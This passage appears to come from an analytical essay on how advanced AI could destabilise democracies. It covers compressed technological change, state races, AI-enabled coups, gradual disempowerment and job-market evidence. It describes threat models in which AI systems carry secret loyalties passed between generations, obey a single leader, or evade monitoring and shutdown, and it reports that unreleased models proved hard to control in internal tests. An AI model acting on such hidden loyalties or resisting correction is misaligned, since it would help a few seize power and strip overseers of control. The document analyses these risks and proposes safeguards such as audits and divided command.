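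Bostrom had partly anticipated this idea by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the full map is impossible, and recalls that Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Such mistakes are a reason to attempt the map, but they don't show that it would work. The map would be imprecise for AI, since no theory predicts a system's abilities from its design. A good map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, which was the problem Szilard faced. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

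Ćirković also suggests that totalitarian rule produces many of the people who want to destroy everything and would use a black ball to do it, so mass surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. In the earlier arithmetic about motives, doubling the number of willing destroyers from 5,000 to 10,000 also adds only 7.5 percentage points to the risk of devastation. The direct political harm of surveillance is a stronger reason for caution.

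### A century in a decade

Each of Bostrom's routes begins with a particular kind of technology, but a society might also fail because too many manageable inventions arrive at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it began. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have decided how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who helped negotiate, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a far riskier course.

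If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but shorter, so the danger comes from the things that stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture this another way, with technology advancing at its real pace but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions with fixed timetables have the same problem. American drug regulators had to give 15 days' public notice before their advisers could meet, which may have helped delay approval of the first Covid vaccine. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does today, a parliament elected every four years would face what is now forty years' worth of change between elections. An annual budget would have to cover a decade's worth, and a lawsuit that took three years to reach the highest court would get there after thirty years' worth of change.

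Some of these delays serve a purpose. Notice periods let opponents prepare, and a second vote gives legislators time to change their minds. If every decision seems too urgent for such delays, power moves to whoever can act within hours, usually the head of government. Overload could lead to upheaval without anyone plotting it, as emergency decrees gradually replace laws. But parliaments can move quickly when they have to. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in 2020 and set most of it to expire after two years.

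MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches humanity's total research effort, provided that companies keep scaling it up. They use a standard model of research:

growth rate of technology = α S^λ A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 620-fold. Their conservative projection is that AI would increase research effort about 10 million-fold in that decade.

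Research also needs laboratories and physical work. If these contribute 30% of research effort and do not grow, the amount of thinking has to increase about 10,000-fold instead, which is still far below the projection. But this calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If a drug trial has to follow patients for three years, more thinking will not shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that simulations can replace some experiments, that AI could design the rest much better, and that progress in mathematics or computer science could raise the average even if medicine made none.

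Estimates of the average rate of progress may be right, but political strain depends on which fields speed up. A single new weapon can overwhelm a parliament that could ignore a hundred new theorems. An assessor should therefore look for rapid progress in the technologies that governments have to regulate, even if overall progress speeds up by much less than tenfold.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn described a slower version of this problem in 1922. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought inventions tend to accumulate exponentially because each new one gives people more elements to combine. Institutions have to adapt, but they usually do so late, a delay Ogburn called "cultural lag". *Cultural Lag* describes one of his examples, the car, which could soon go much faster than the roads of the time allowed. He also knew that ideas sometimes change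 before technology does, as Buddhism did in India.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add the problem of a growing backlog. Suppose institutions take twenty years to adapt to a major invention, so at today's pace they are always twenty years behind. If technology moves ten times as fast and they still take twenty years, they fall behind by what would now be two centuries of change. If AI helps officials adapt in two years, the backlog returns to its present size. A forecaster who assumes that invention will speed up but government will not has therefore already assumed the crisis.

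A long lag need not end in upheaval either. In *Social Change*, his 1924 review of Ogburn's book, Allport mentions the damage that industrial life did to families, which lasted until countries introduced compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws. Ordinary legislation eventually dealt with much of the harm.

Critics also complained that the idea was subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes its popularity partly to the way it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. An employer may say that labour law has fallen behind the technology, while a union says that the employer adopted the technology too soon. An assessor can reduce this problem by measuring something definite, such as the months between a serious AI accident and the first binding rule about it.

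### The race between states

Overload would be easier to prevent if governments could agree to slow down, but each may fear that a rival will not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a state complete dominance over states without it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI before any rival. People who hold these views believe that slowing down risks rule by an authoritarian power.

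*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes such a race but gives an example of the reasoning behind it. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

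Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, they argue, China would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building a superintelligence, because such a system could threaten China's survival by disabling its nuclear weapons. China might use a cyberattack or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

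The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what superintelligence means, the project stayed secret, or China expected to win. In the first case, there would be no race to win. Secrecy would be difficult because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because if China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

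The numerical example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brings more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk from racing exceeds 20%, and holding back becomes safer. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but anyone who argues for a race on these grounds has to include the risk of war.

Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs:

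| What the two states do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the state that races, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even weak trust in the other state is enough.

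The result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If it is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it believes the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth more than 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman set the prize low because they expect even a winner to face war, loss of control or a seizure of power by the few people in charge of the system. A leader who thinks the system will be easy to control, and expects to be among those few, may value the prize much more highly.

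They also expect that inspectors could check an agreement, because the necessary data centres would be hard to hide. They concede that checking would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of training runs. Kaplan reports that most recent progress has come from better algorithms, which gives some reason for concern.

Their argument works best against people who promise total dominance. If AI improves gradually and rivals stay close behind, a government can seek a modest lead without threatening anyone's survival, so its rivals have less reason to attack. But governments act on what they believe, and two states that wrongly expected a decisive advantage could still start a war over it, much as Vinge feared in 1998. Even without a war, a democracy in such a race might put its laboratories under military secrecy and hide their work from its parliament.

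### The list of routes

MacAskill and Moorhouse add several dangers to these. AI systems might pursue aims of their own and take control from people. AI might also become so persuasive that many people believe falsehoods, or people might distrust it so much that they ignore good evidence. Technologies that nobody has imagined may bring further dangers, so an assessor should reserve some probability for dangers missing from the list.

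The table combines these routes with the ones people most often associate with automation. Several could happen together, so their probabilities cannot simply be added.

| Route | Mechanism | First visible sign | What would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap mass destruction | A few willing people can make a weapon that once needed a state, and governments respond with emergency rule | Small groups come close to succeeding with such weapons | Control of scarce materials; vaccines and other defences |
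| Safe first strike | A state can destroy its rival's power to retaliate, so both have reason to attack first | Nuclear states shorten their launch procedures | Weapons that survive an attack; inspected treaties |
| Many small harms | Each person or firm gains from an act that ruins everyone when most do it | Total damage keeps rising although nobody breaks the law | Taxes or limits that all large economies enforce |
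| Hidden danger | Developers sincerely believe that a technology is safe, and are wrong | Test results fall far outside the predicted range | Independent checks; small trials first |
| Permanent emergency | A government takes extreme powers against a real threat and keeps them | It renews the powers after the threat has passed | Expiry dates; several bodies that must each consent |
| Overload by speed | Decisions come too fast for parliaments and courts, so leaders rule by decree | Decrees replace votes on major questions about technology | Fast procedures agreed in advance; slower release of new systems |
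| Race between states | Fear of a rival's superintelligence leads to sabotage, war or military control at home | States threaten each other's data centres | Limits that each side can verify |
| Loss of control of AI | AI systems pursue aims of their own and resist correction | Systems in use evade monitoring or shutdown | Testing and containment before release |
| Loss of shared facts | Persuasive AI, or distrust of all evidence, leaves citizens unable to agree on who won an election | Many voters reject a result that independent auditors have confirmed | Trusted ways to check sources and count votes |
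| Seizure of power | Whoever controls machine soldiers and officials no longer needs people to obey | One office gains sole command of armed machines | Divided command; machines that refuse unlawful orders |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments depend less and less on citizens' work and taxes | Taxes on wages supply a shrinking share of revenue | Political rights and incomes that do not depend on work |
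| Public revolt | People who lose work or status stop accepting the government | Protests spread across regions and occupations, and police hesitate to act | Secure incomes; elections that can change policy |
| Something not listed | Unknown | Serious political strain that no other row explains | Regular revision of the list |

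## Tracing how machine labour could change who holds power

Two of the routes on the list, the seizure of power and gradual disempowerment, both assume that rulers need people to work, pay taxes, run offices and carry weapons, and so must keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If machines could do all of this, rulers might no longer need that cooperation.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace much of modern democracy to this need. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about the rich, who have always needed other people's labour and skill to make their capital productive. He thinks that if AI and robots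 ended this dependence, elites would have no reason to support public education or a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work, and usually only if many of them can refuse together. Slave-owning societies, for example, depended heavily on the work of slaves but gave them no political rights.

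### Work, taxes, offices and weapons

A strike does an employer little harm if machines can take over the same day, but that requires machines that can do nearly all of the necessary work. Until then, a few hundred engineers who keep the electricity on may have more leverage than a hundred thousand clerks, so automation could concentrate the power to strike in a small group long before it ends that power.

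A government that relies on taxes on wages and spending loses revenue when its citizens are poor or out of work, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. Most rich countries are far from that point. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on company profits supplied roughly 12% of revenue in 2022. Dependence on a few companies would also give those companies influence over the government, so citizens could lose influence without the government gaining any.

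Human officials can delay an order, interpret it leniently, leak it or resign. Machine officials might do none of this, and there could be far more of them. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap machine labour, a government could investigate every minor offence by its opponents while overlooking those of its friends.

Soldiers matter most in a crisis. If a plot needs twenty officers, and each is 90% likely to go along and decides independently, all twenty will cooperate only about 12% of the time. If it needs five, all five will cooperate about 59% of the time, and a plot that needs no officers avoids the problem. Real officers watch one another, so either refusal or obedience can spread quickly, and a plotter can't be sure which will.

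The order in which machines take over these jobs affects the forecast. A sudden seizure of power requires only enough force to prevail, so it could happen while most people still had jobs. The slow route requires machines to take over much of the work and supply much of the revenue. A coup with machine soldiers could happen even if AI never learned to do most paid work, and such a coup would not test the claim about 2035 and 2045.

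### The sudden route

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Such robots do not exist yet. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, and that advanced AI could weaken this protection through three risk factors.

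Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for a machine workforce that obeys one leader instead of an institution. In one scenario, a country in a tense dispute with a rival hurriedly buys machine soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The makers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A later president could use the machines for a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

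A machine may also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry or army that uses it while working for somebody else. Leaders of AI companies are best placed to arrange this, especially once they have replaced most of their researchers with AI and few people are left to notice. One generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next. Forethought accepts that the hidden aims researchers had produced by 2025 were crude and easy to find, and that detection methods will improve too. The danger is greatest if one company is so far ahead that outside auditors cannot understand its systems.

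The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If everyone had equally good systems, rivals could keep one another in check. Forethought expects fewer leading projects as costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's research, or as a government merges projects for security. Within a project, managers may restrict the strongest models for good safety reasons but keep access for themselves. Automating research would narrow access further, since there would be no human researchers who needed to use the models.

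These factors favour different people. A head of state or general has the authority to demand singular loyalty, a company's chief executive has the best opportunity to create a secret loyalty, and any of them might gain exclusive access. The factors can also combine. For example, an executive whose AI workers obey only him could have them build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys.

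Even without machine soldiers, a president with far better AI advisers than the opposition might win elections by large margins, prosecute critics selectively and find gaps in the constitution. Most of that could be legal. It would become an upheaval if the president then dissolved parliament or ignored the courts. Machine officials would make it harder for anyone inside the government to stop this.

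### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or evade a company's security. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and divide command, so that no single official controlled enough machines to take power. Companies would share their strongest systems with auditors, oversight bodies and more than one branch of government. Forethought also advises against merging all development into one national project unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

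Using several suppliers can make a coup less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier's systems independently have a 5% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, and that a coup needs the machines of two suppliers. With two suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10%, but the chance that both are compromised is only 0.25%. Even then, the two might be loyal to different people. This protection largely disappears if both suppliers used the same AI to design their products, since one flaw could then affect both.

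It is hard to make machines follow the law when people disagree about what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may each say that the other is breaking the law. A machine that refuses orders whenever the law is unclear would be useless in a war, and one that accepts any plausible justification would give no protection against unlawful orders. Human soldiers face the same problem and sometimes choose badly, but thousands of soldiers each judge for themselves, whereas identical machines would probably all make the same choice.

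A leader who wanted power could also try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that one side alone cannot change some of them, such as the terms of a supplier contract. Some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and the safeguards might prevent that. Forethought also thinks that powerful people share an interest in making a coup impossible if they do not know which of them could carry one out. This argument works only while nobody has a clear lead, which is a good reason to agree on the rules early.

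Of the three factors, singular loyalty requires the least speculation about technology. According to Forethought, existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. If an army removed the operators and changed nothing else, it would also remove the legal check.

### The slow route

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence without a plot or a sudden jump in AI ability. They distinguish two kinds of control that keep large institutions working in people's interest. People exercise explicit control when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have implicit control, because economies, cultures and states stop working if people do not take part. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never lived without it.

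Wages connect what firms produce to what people want. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make coffee because people who earn wages buy it. If machines did the work, most of the money would go to whoever owned the machines, and firms would produce what those owners wanted. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower and more expensive, so competition would push even reluctant firms to automate. People might also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines more necessary.

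Wages could rise for some time before this happened. When machines do most tasks cheaply, the few tasks that still need people limit total output, so employers pay more for them. Once machines can do almost all of those too, workers compete for the few that remain, and wages collapse. A simple model by Kulveit and colleagues illustrates this path, with wages collapsing before full automation. Rising wages in the early 2030s would therefore be weak evidence against the slow route.

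The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea can keep spreading even when it ruins the people who believe it. One early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and people did most of the spreading because they found it fascinating.

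As in the sudden route, states would stop needing citizens' taxes and human soldiers and police, but the change would be gradual. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that legislators might ask AI for advice on what to pass, then let it write the text, and finally rely on it to explain existing law. Citizens could still vote, but they and their representatives might not understand what they were voting for.

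These institutions may correct one another, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also work the other way. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could lobby for rules that favour automation and advertise its benefits. As more people lost their wages, they would have less money to oppose the company, while the government would come to rely on the company's taxes and have less reason to listen to the public.

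Attempts to fix one institution can make another more dangerous. If the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people who used to support the state now depend on it. Similarly, a state that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI gains more control over what they can say.

People might lose power and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, and compare it to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which may have more ways to make and share art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy.

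The test claim is a poor fit for this route. In 2045, a country could still hold elections and obey its courts while its citizens decided almost nothing important, and the claim would be false. Anyone concerned about this loss of influence would need a separate forecast with its own measures.

The argument also shows the direction of the pressures better than their strength. Citizens would start with votes, savings and jobs, and could use them to pass laws while they still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect companies and rival states to push back, but no way to tell who would win. Critics complain that such accounts leave out resistance.

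### The comparison with oil states

No country has run without its people's labour, so writers turn to the closest comparison, the "rentier state". Political scientists use this term for a country whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government can pay the army and a small elite to stay loyal without taxing the public, which leaves the public with less bargaining power. These countries tend to have poorer citizens and less accountable governments than their wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the equivalent danger from AI the "intelligence curse".

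The record of oil states is mixed. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and the rulers who took power in that decade each stayed for more than forty years. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

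Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. A ruler with oil has little economic reason to provide welfare, but may provide it to survive if he fears a revolt. If Omanis benefited because they could threaten their sultan, a sultan with machine soldiers might have behaved more like the ruler of Equatorial Guinea.

Norway is a more reassuring case. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it saved much of the income in a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion. Similarly, Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that oil discoveries made most countries less democratic but did not weaken democracy in those that were already fairly democratic. The test claim concerns long-established democracies, so Norway is a better comparison than Equatorial Guinea. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norwegians still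 work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example cannot show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need its citizens to do these things.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make rulers either less or more dependent on other people. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, but AI might do those jobs too. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI will probably keep improving. On the other hand, an oil state can sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, but if AI displaced workers everywhere, companies would have fewer customers with wages to spend. Data centres also depend on chips, electricity and spare parts from many suppliers, any of whom could cut them off. The comparison makes it plausible that governments would neglect citizens they did not need, but it helps little in estimating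 how often an old democracy would fail.

### Rivals, laws, shares and pensions

Competition among the many states and several companies developing AI makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it could speed up the gradual loss of influence. Forethought considers a single dominant project much more dangerous than several, but still sees a serious risk with several. A president needs to overpower only his own country, and rival companies may be unable to stop him if he controls the army. The gradual loss could speed up because a company that keeps its staff may lose to one that replaces them, and a state that insists on human officers may fear losing to one that does not.

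Laws and property rights are another obstacle. Even a government that does not need its citizens must win lawsuits and elections, and a machine's owner is responsible for what it does. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people make, interpret and enforce the law, and that states have seized property and revoked rights before. A court order works because officials and police carry it out. If machines did this instead, enforcement would depend on how they were trained. This could make the law stronger, since a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The outcome would depend on who wrote the machine's rules and who could check them.

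If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, citizens could become owners too. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, argues that inequality is only part of the problem. It says society would also lose its incentive to care about people once their work no longer mattered, and existing powers would become more entrenched. Shares are a legal claim, so their owners would still need a court to enforce it. Norwegians, for example, own their sovereign wealth fund through the state, and none of them can withdraw an equal share, about $300,000.

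What people own also matters. If a family's savings earn 5% a year while the economy grows by 20% a year, after ten years the family is 63% richer but its share of the economy has fallen by almost three quarters. A family that owns shares in a broad range of the growing companies can keep up. Wide ownership would therefore help a good deal, provided people acquire their shares before the largest gains and the courts keep protecting their ownership rights.

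Pensioners already keep their political power without working. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* models why they do so well. Political pressure takes time, and people who could earn little by working give up less income when they spend time on it, so the old can do more of it. Almost everyone also expects to grow old, while few people expect to change sex, race or even occupation, so younger people have some reason to accept policies that favour the old.

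Both parts of this model could apply to people whom AI replaces. They would have time for politics, and most people who still had jobs could expect to lose them too, so mass unemployment might make citizens more active and more united. But the model describes groups competing for favours from a government that responds to pressure, while other people still earn the money.

### What the job figures show

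The evidence on employment so far concerns only the beginning of this chain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall has come mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

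The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the larger figure also assumes that an old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They also found that the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That difference is small, but it is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a general slowdown. Separately, the *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, finds that employment is growing more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Exposure measures how much of a job AI could plausibly do, not whether an employer has adopted it.

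Call centres should show the effect early, because chatbots answer routine questions well. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight and none of the earlier ones. Such a long run of declines after steady growth is hard to dismiss as chance.

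Yet outsourcing is still growing in some of the countries that people expected AI to hurt most. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing firms in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and that the number is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. This growth is compatible with a shrinking world total, because work can move to cheaper countries and the Philippine figure includes software and office work as well as call centres.

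None of these figures measures political power. The 1.5 million missing American jobs amount to about 1% of the country's workforce, and the people who did not get them can still vote and mostly find other work. Weak demand for labour does reduce workers' bargaining power, but recessions do that too and democracies usually survive them. Testing the slow route would require different data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Those measures, and the share of government revenue that comes from wages, would be better evidence about power than the employment figures.

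### Models that stay inside the company

There is more direct evidence about exclusive access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, reports that both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to present the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the evidence for the difference in ability goes beyond rumour.

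Forethought predicted in 2025 that companies would withhold their most powerful systems for safety reasons, and that this would concentrate capabilities among a few people. It proposes sharing strong models more widely, but this conflicts with the safety reasons for withholding them. Giving access to auditors and several branches of government is a compromise, since it lets more people check the company without putting the model on sale. Mills reports another idea, that companies offer science and business products built on their strongest models without giving the public direct access to those models. That would spread the benefits, but the company would still decide what each user could do.

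A stronger model does not by itself give a company political power, however. Neither company commands an army, and each can watch the other more easily than if only one had such a model. Sources told Mills that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A system that its makers cannot control is dangerous, but they could not rely on it to help with a coup. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

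The public knows about this debate because employees talked to a reporter. The companies still need hundreds of people who understand their strongest models, and some of those people object when they think executives are putting profit before safety. If AI takes over the companies' research, fewer people will be in a position to object.

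## Allowing for how people react, before and after the technology arrives

AI company employees who object to their employers' plans are reacting partly to machines nobody has built yet. Voters, unions, investors and governments also react in advance, and their actions can speed the technology up, slow it down or change who benefits from it. Any forecast about 2045 therefore depends on how people respond over the next two decades, including how they respond to forecasts.

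### Feedback that slows a decline

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. Jedlička examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. In her scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up together until society collapses.

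According to Jedlička, both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, workers who lose their wages also lose political influence, so governments protect them less and employers automate more. But feedback can also work against a change. The same workers may elect a government that taxes automation, which slows it down. A forecast that leaves out such responses will predict too steady a decline.

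Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. That is a reason to think resistance would fail late in the process, and Jedlička does not refute it. It applies much less to the early years, when police officers and soldiers are still human and strikes can still do damage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice what they are losing, and organise, while they can still stop it.

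### Five social mechanisms

Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could push events off a smooth path. The first is interpretation, because people act on what they believe a technology is doing to them. If a company lays off staff after a bad investment and people blame AI, they will be angry at AI companies whether or not the companies deserve it. Experts disagree about AI and many of them have money at stake, so he expects competing interpretations to persist.

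Interpretations affect politics when people organise around them. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a common cause, and conservatives, social democrats and fascists then organised in response. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. AI often threatens skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI.

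Early choices can also be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. The British Parliament settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them standard. A developer's decision to let anyone download a model is also hard to reverse, because the company cannot take back the copies.

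Governments also differ in how they handle new technology. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both deployment and public discussion, and the United States leaves more to companies. Jedlička concludes that a single global path to disempowerment is unlikely.

Such differences protect the world as a whole, but they could raise the chance that the test claim comes true, because it requires only one country to lose its constitution. Suppose there are twenty long-established democracies, and each has a 1% chance of losing its constitution by 2045. If they are so alike that either all of them lose their constitutions or none do, the chance that at least one does is 1%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

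Jedlička's remaining mechanism is psychological. In a study he cites, young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may later defend it politically. Others may resist it because they feel it limits their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Both responses are plausible, but a study of young children is weak evidence about how adults will vote.

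Jedlička concedes that he has not turned these mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios or a complete predictive model. He also attaches no probabilities to them, which is a serious limitation because mechanisms that push in opposite directions can explain almost any outcome after the event. He is probably right that a smooth decline is less likely than those who forecast it suggest, but he does not show how much less likely. An assessor can still use his list by asking, at each step in a forecast, who would object and what they could do.

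### The social singularity

The most original part of Jedlička's paper is its distinction between two events that people usually treat as one. A technological singularity is a threshold in what machines can do, while a social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that threshold, whether or not machines ever reach it. A response counts as a social singularity only if it is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests, backlash or regulatory delays are not enough on their own.

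Social upheaval could therefore come before the technological singularity and might prevent it. For example, a public that expected superintelligence within five years might force governments to close the laboratories. If resistance failed, superintelligence would arrive after a period of conflict. A government that crushed a revolt against AI might also strengthen the existing order for decades.

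Jedlička writes mostly about resistance, but his definition also covers acceleration. Some companies are spending enormous sums on data centres because they expect superintelligence, and some governments are helping them because they fear a rival. Both are acting on an expectation, so by his definition a social singularity may already have begun, and it is making the technological one more likely.

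The idea is hard to test because Jedlička does not say how large a change of direction has to be. An assessor could set a threshold in advance, such as a major government halting or taking over the development of the most advanced AI and giving the approach of superintelligence as its reason.

### Forecasts that change their own chances

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is the classic account of how an expectation can cause the thing expected. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, and a rumour that it cannot pay its depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out much of their money and cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it started, but the people who spread it can now cite the bank's failure as proof.

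Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. This happens only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, doesn't change its orbit. He also described two countries that each think war is inevitable. Each regards its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat, and their preparations help bring about the war. A race to superintelligence could develop this way even if neither state planned to attack.

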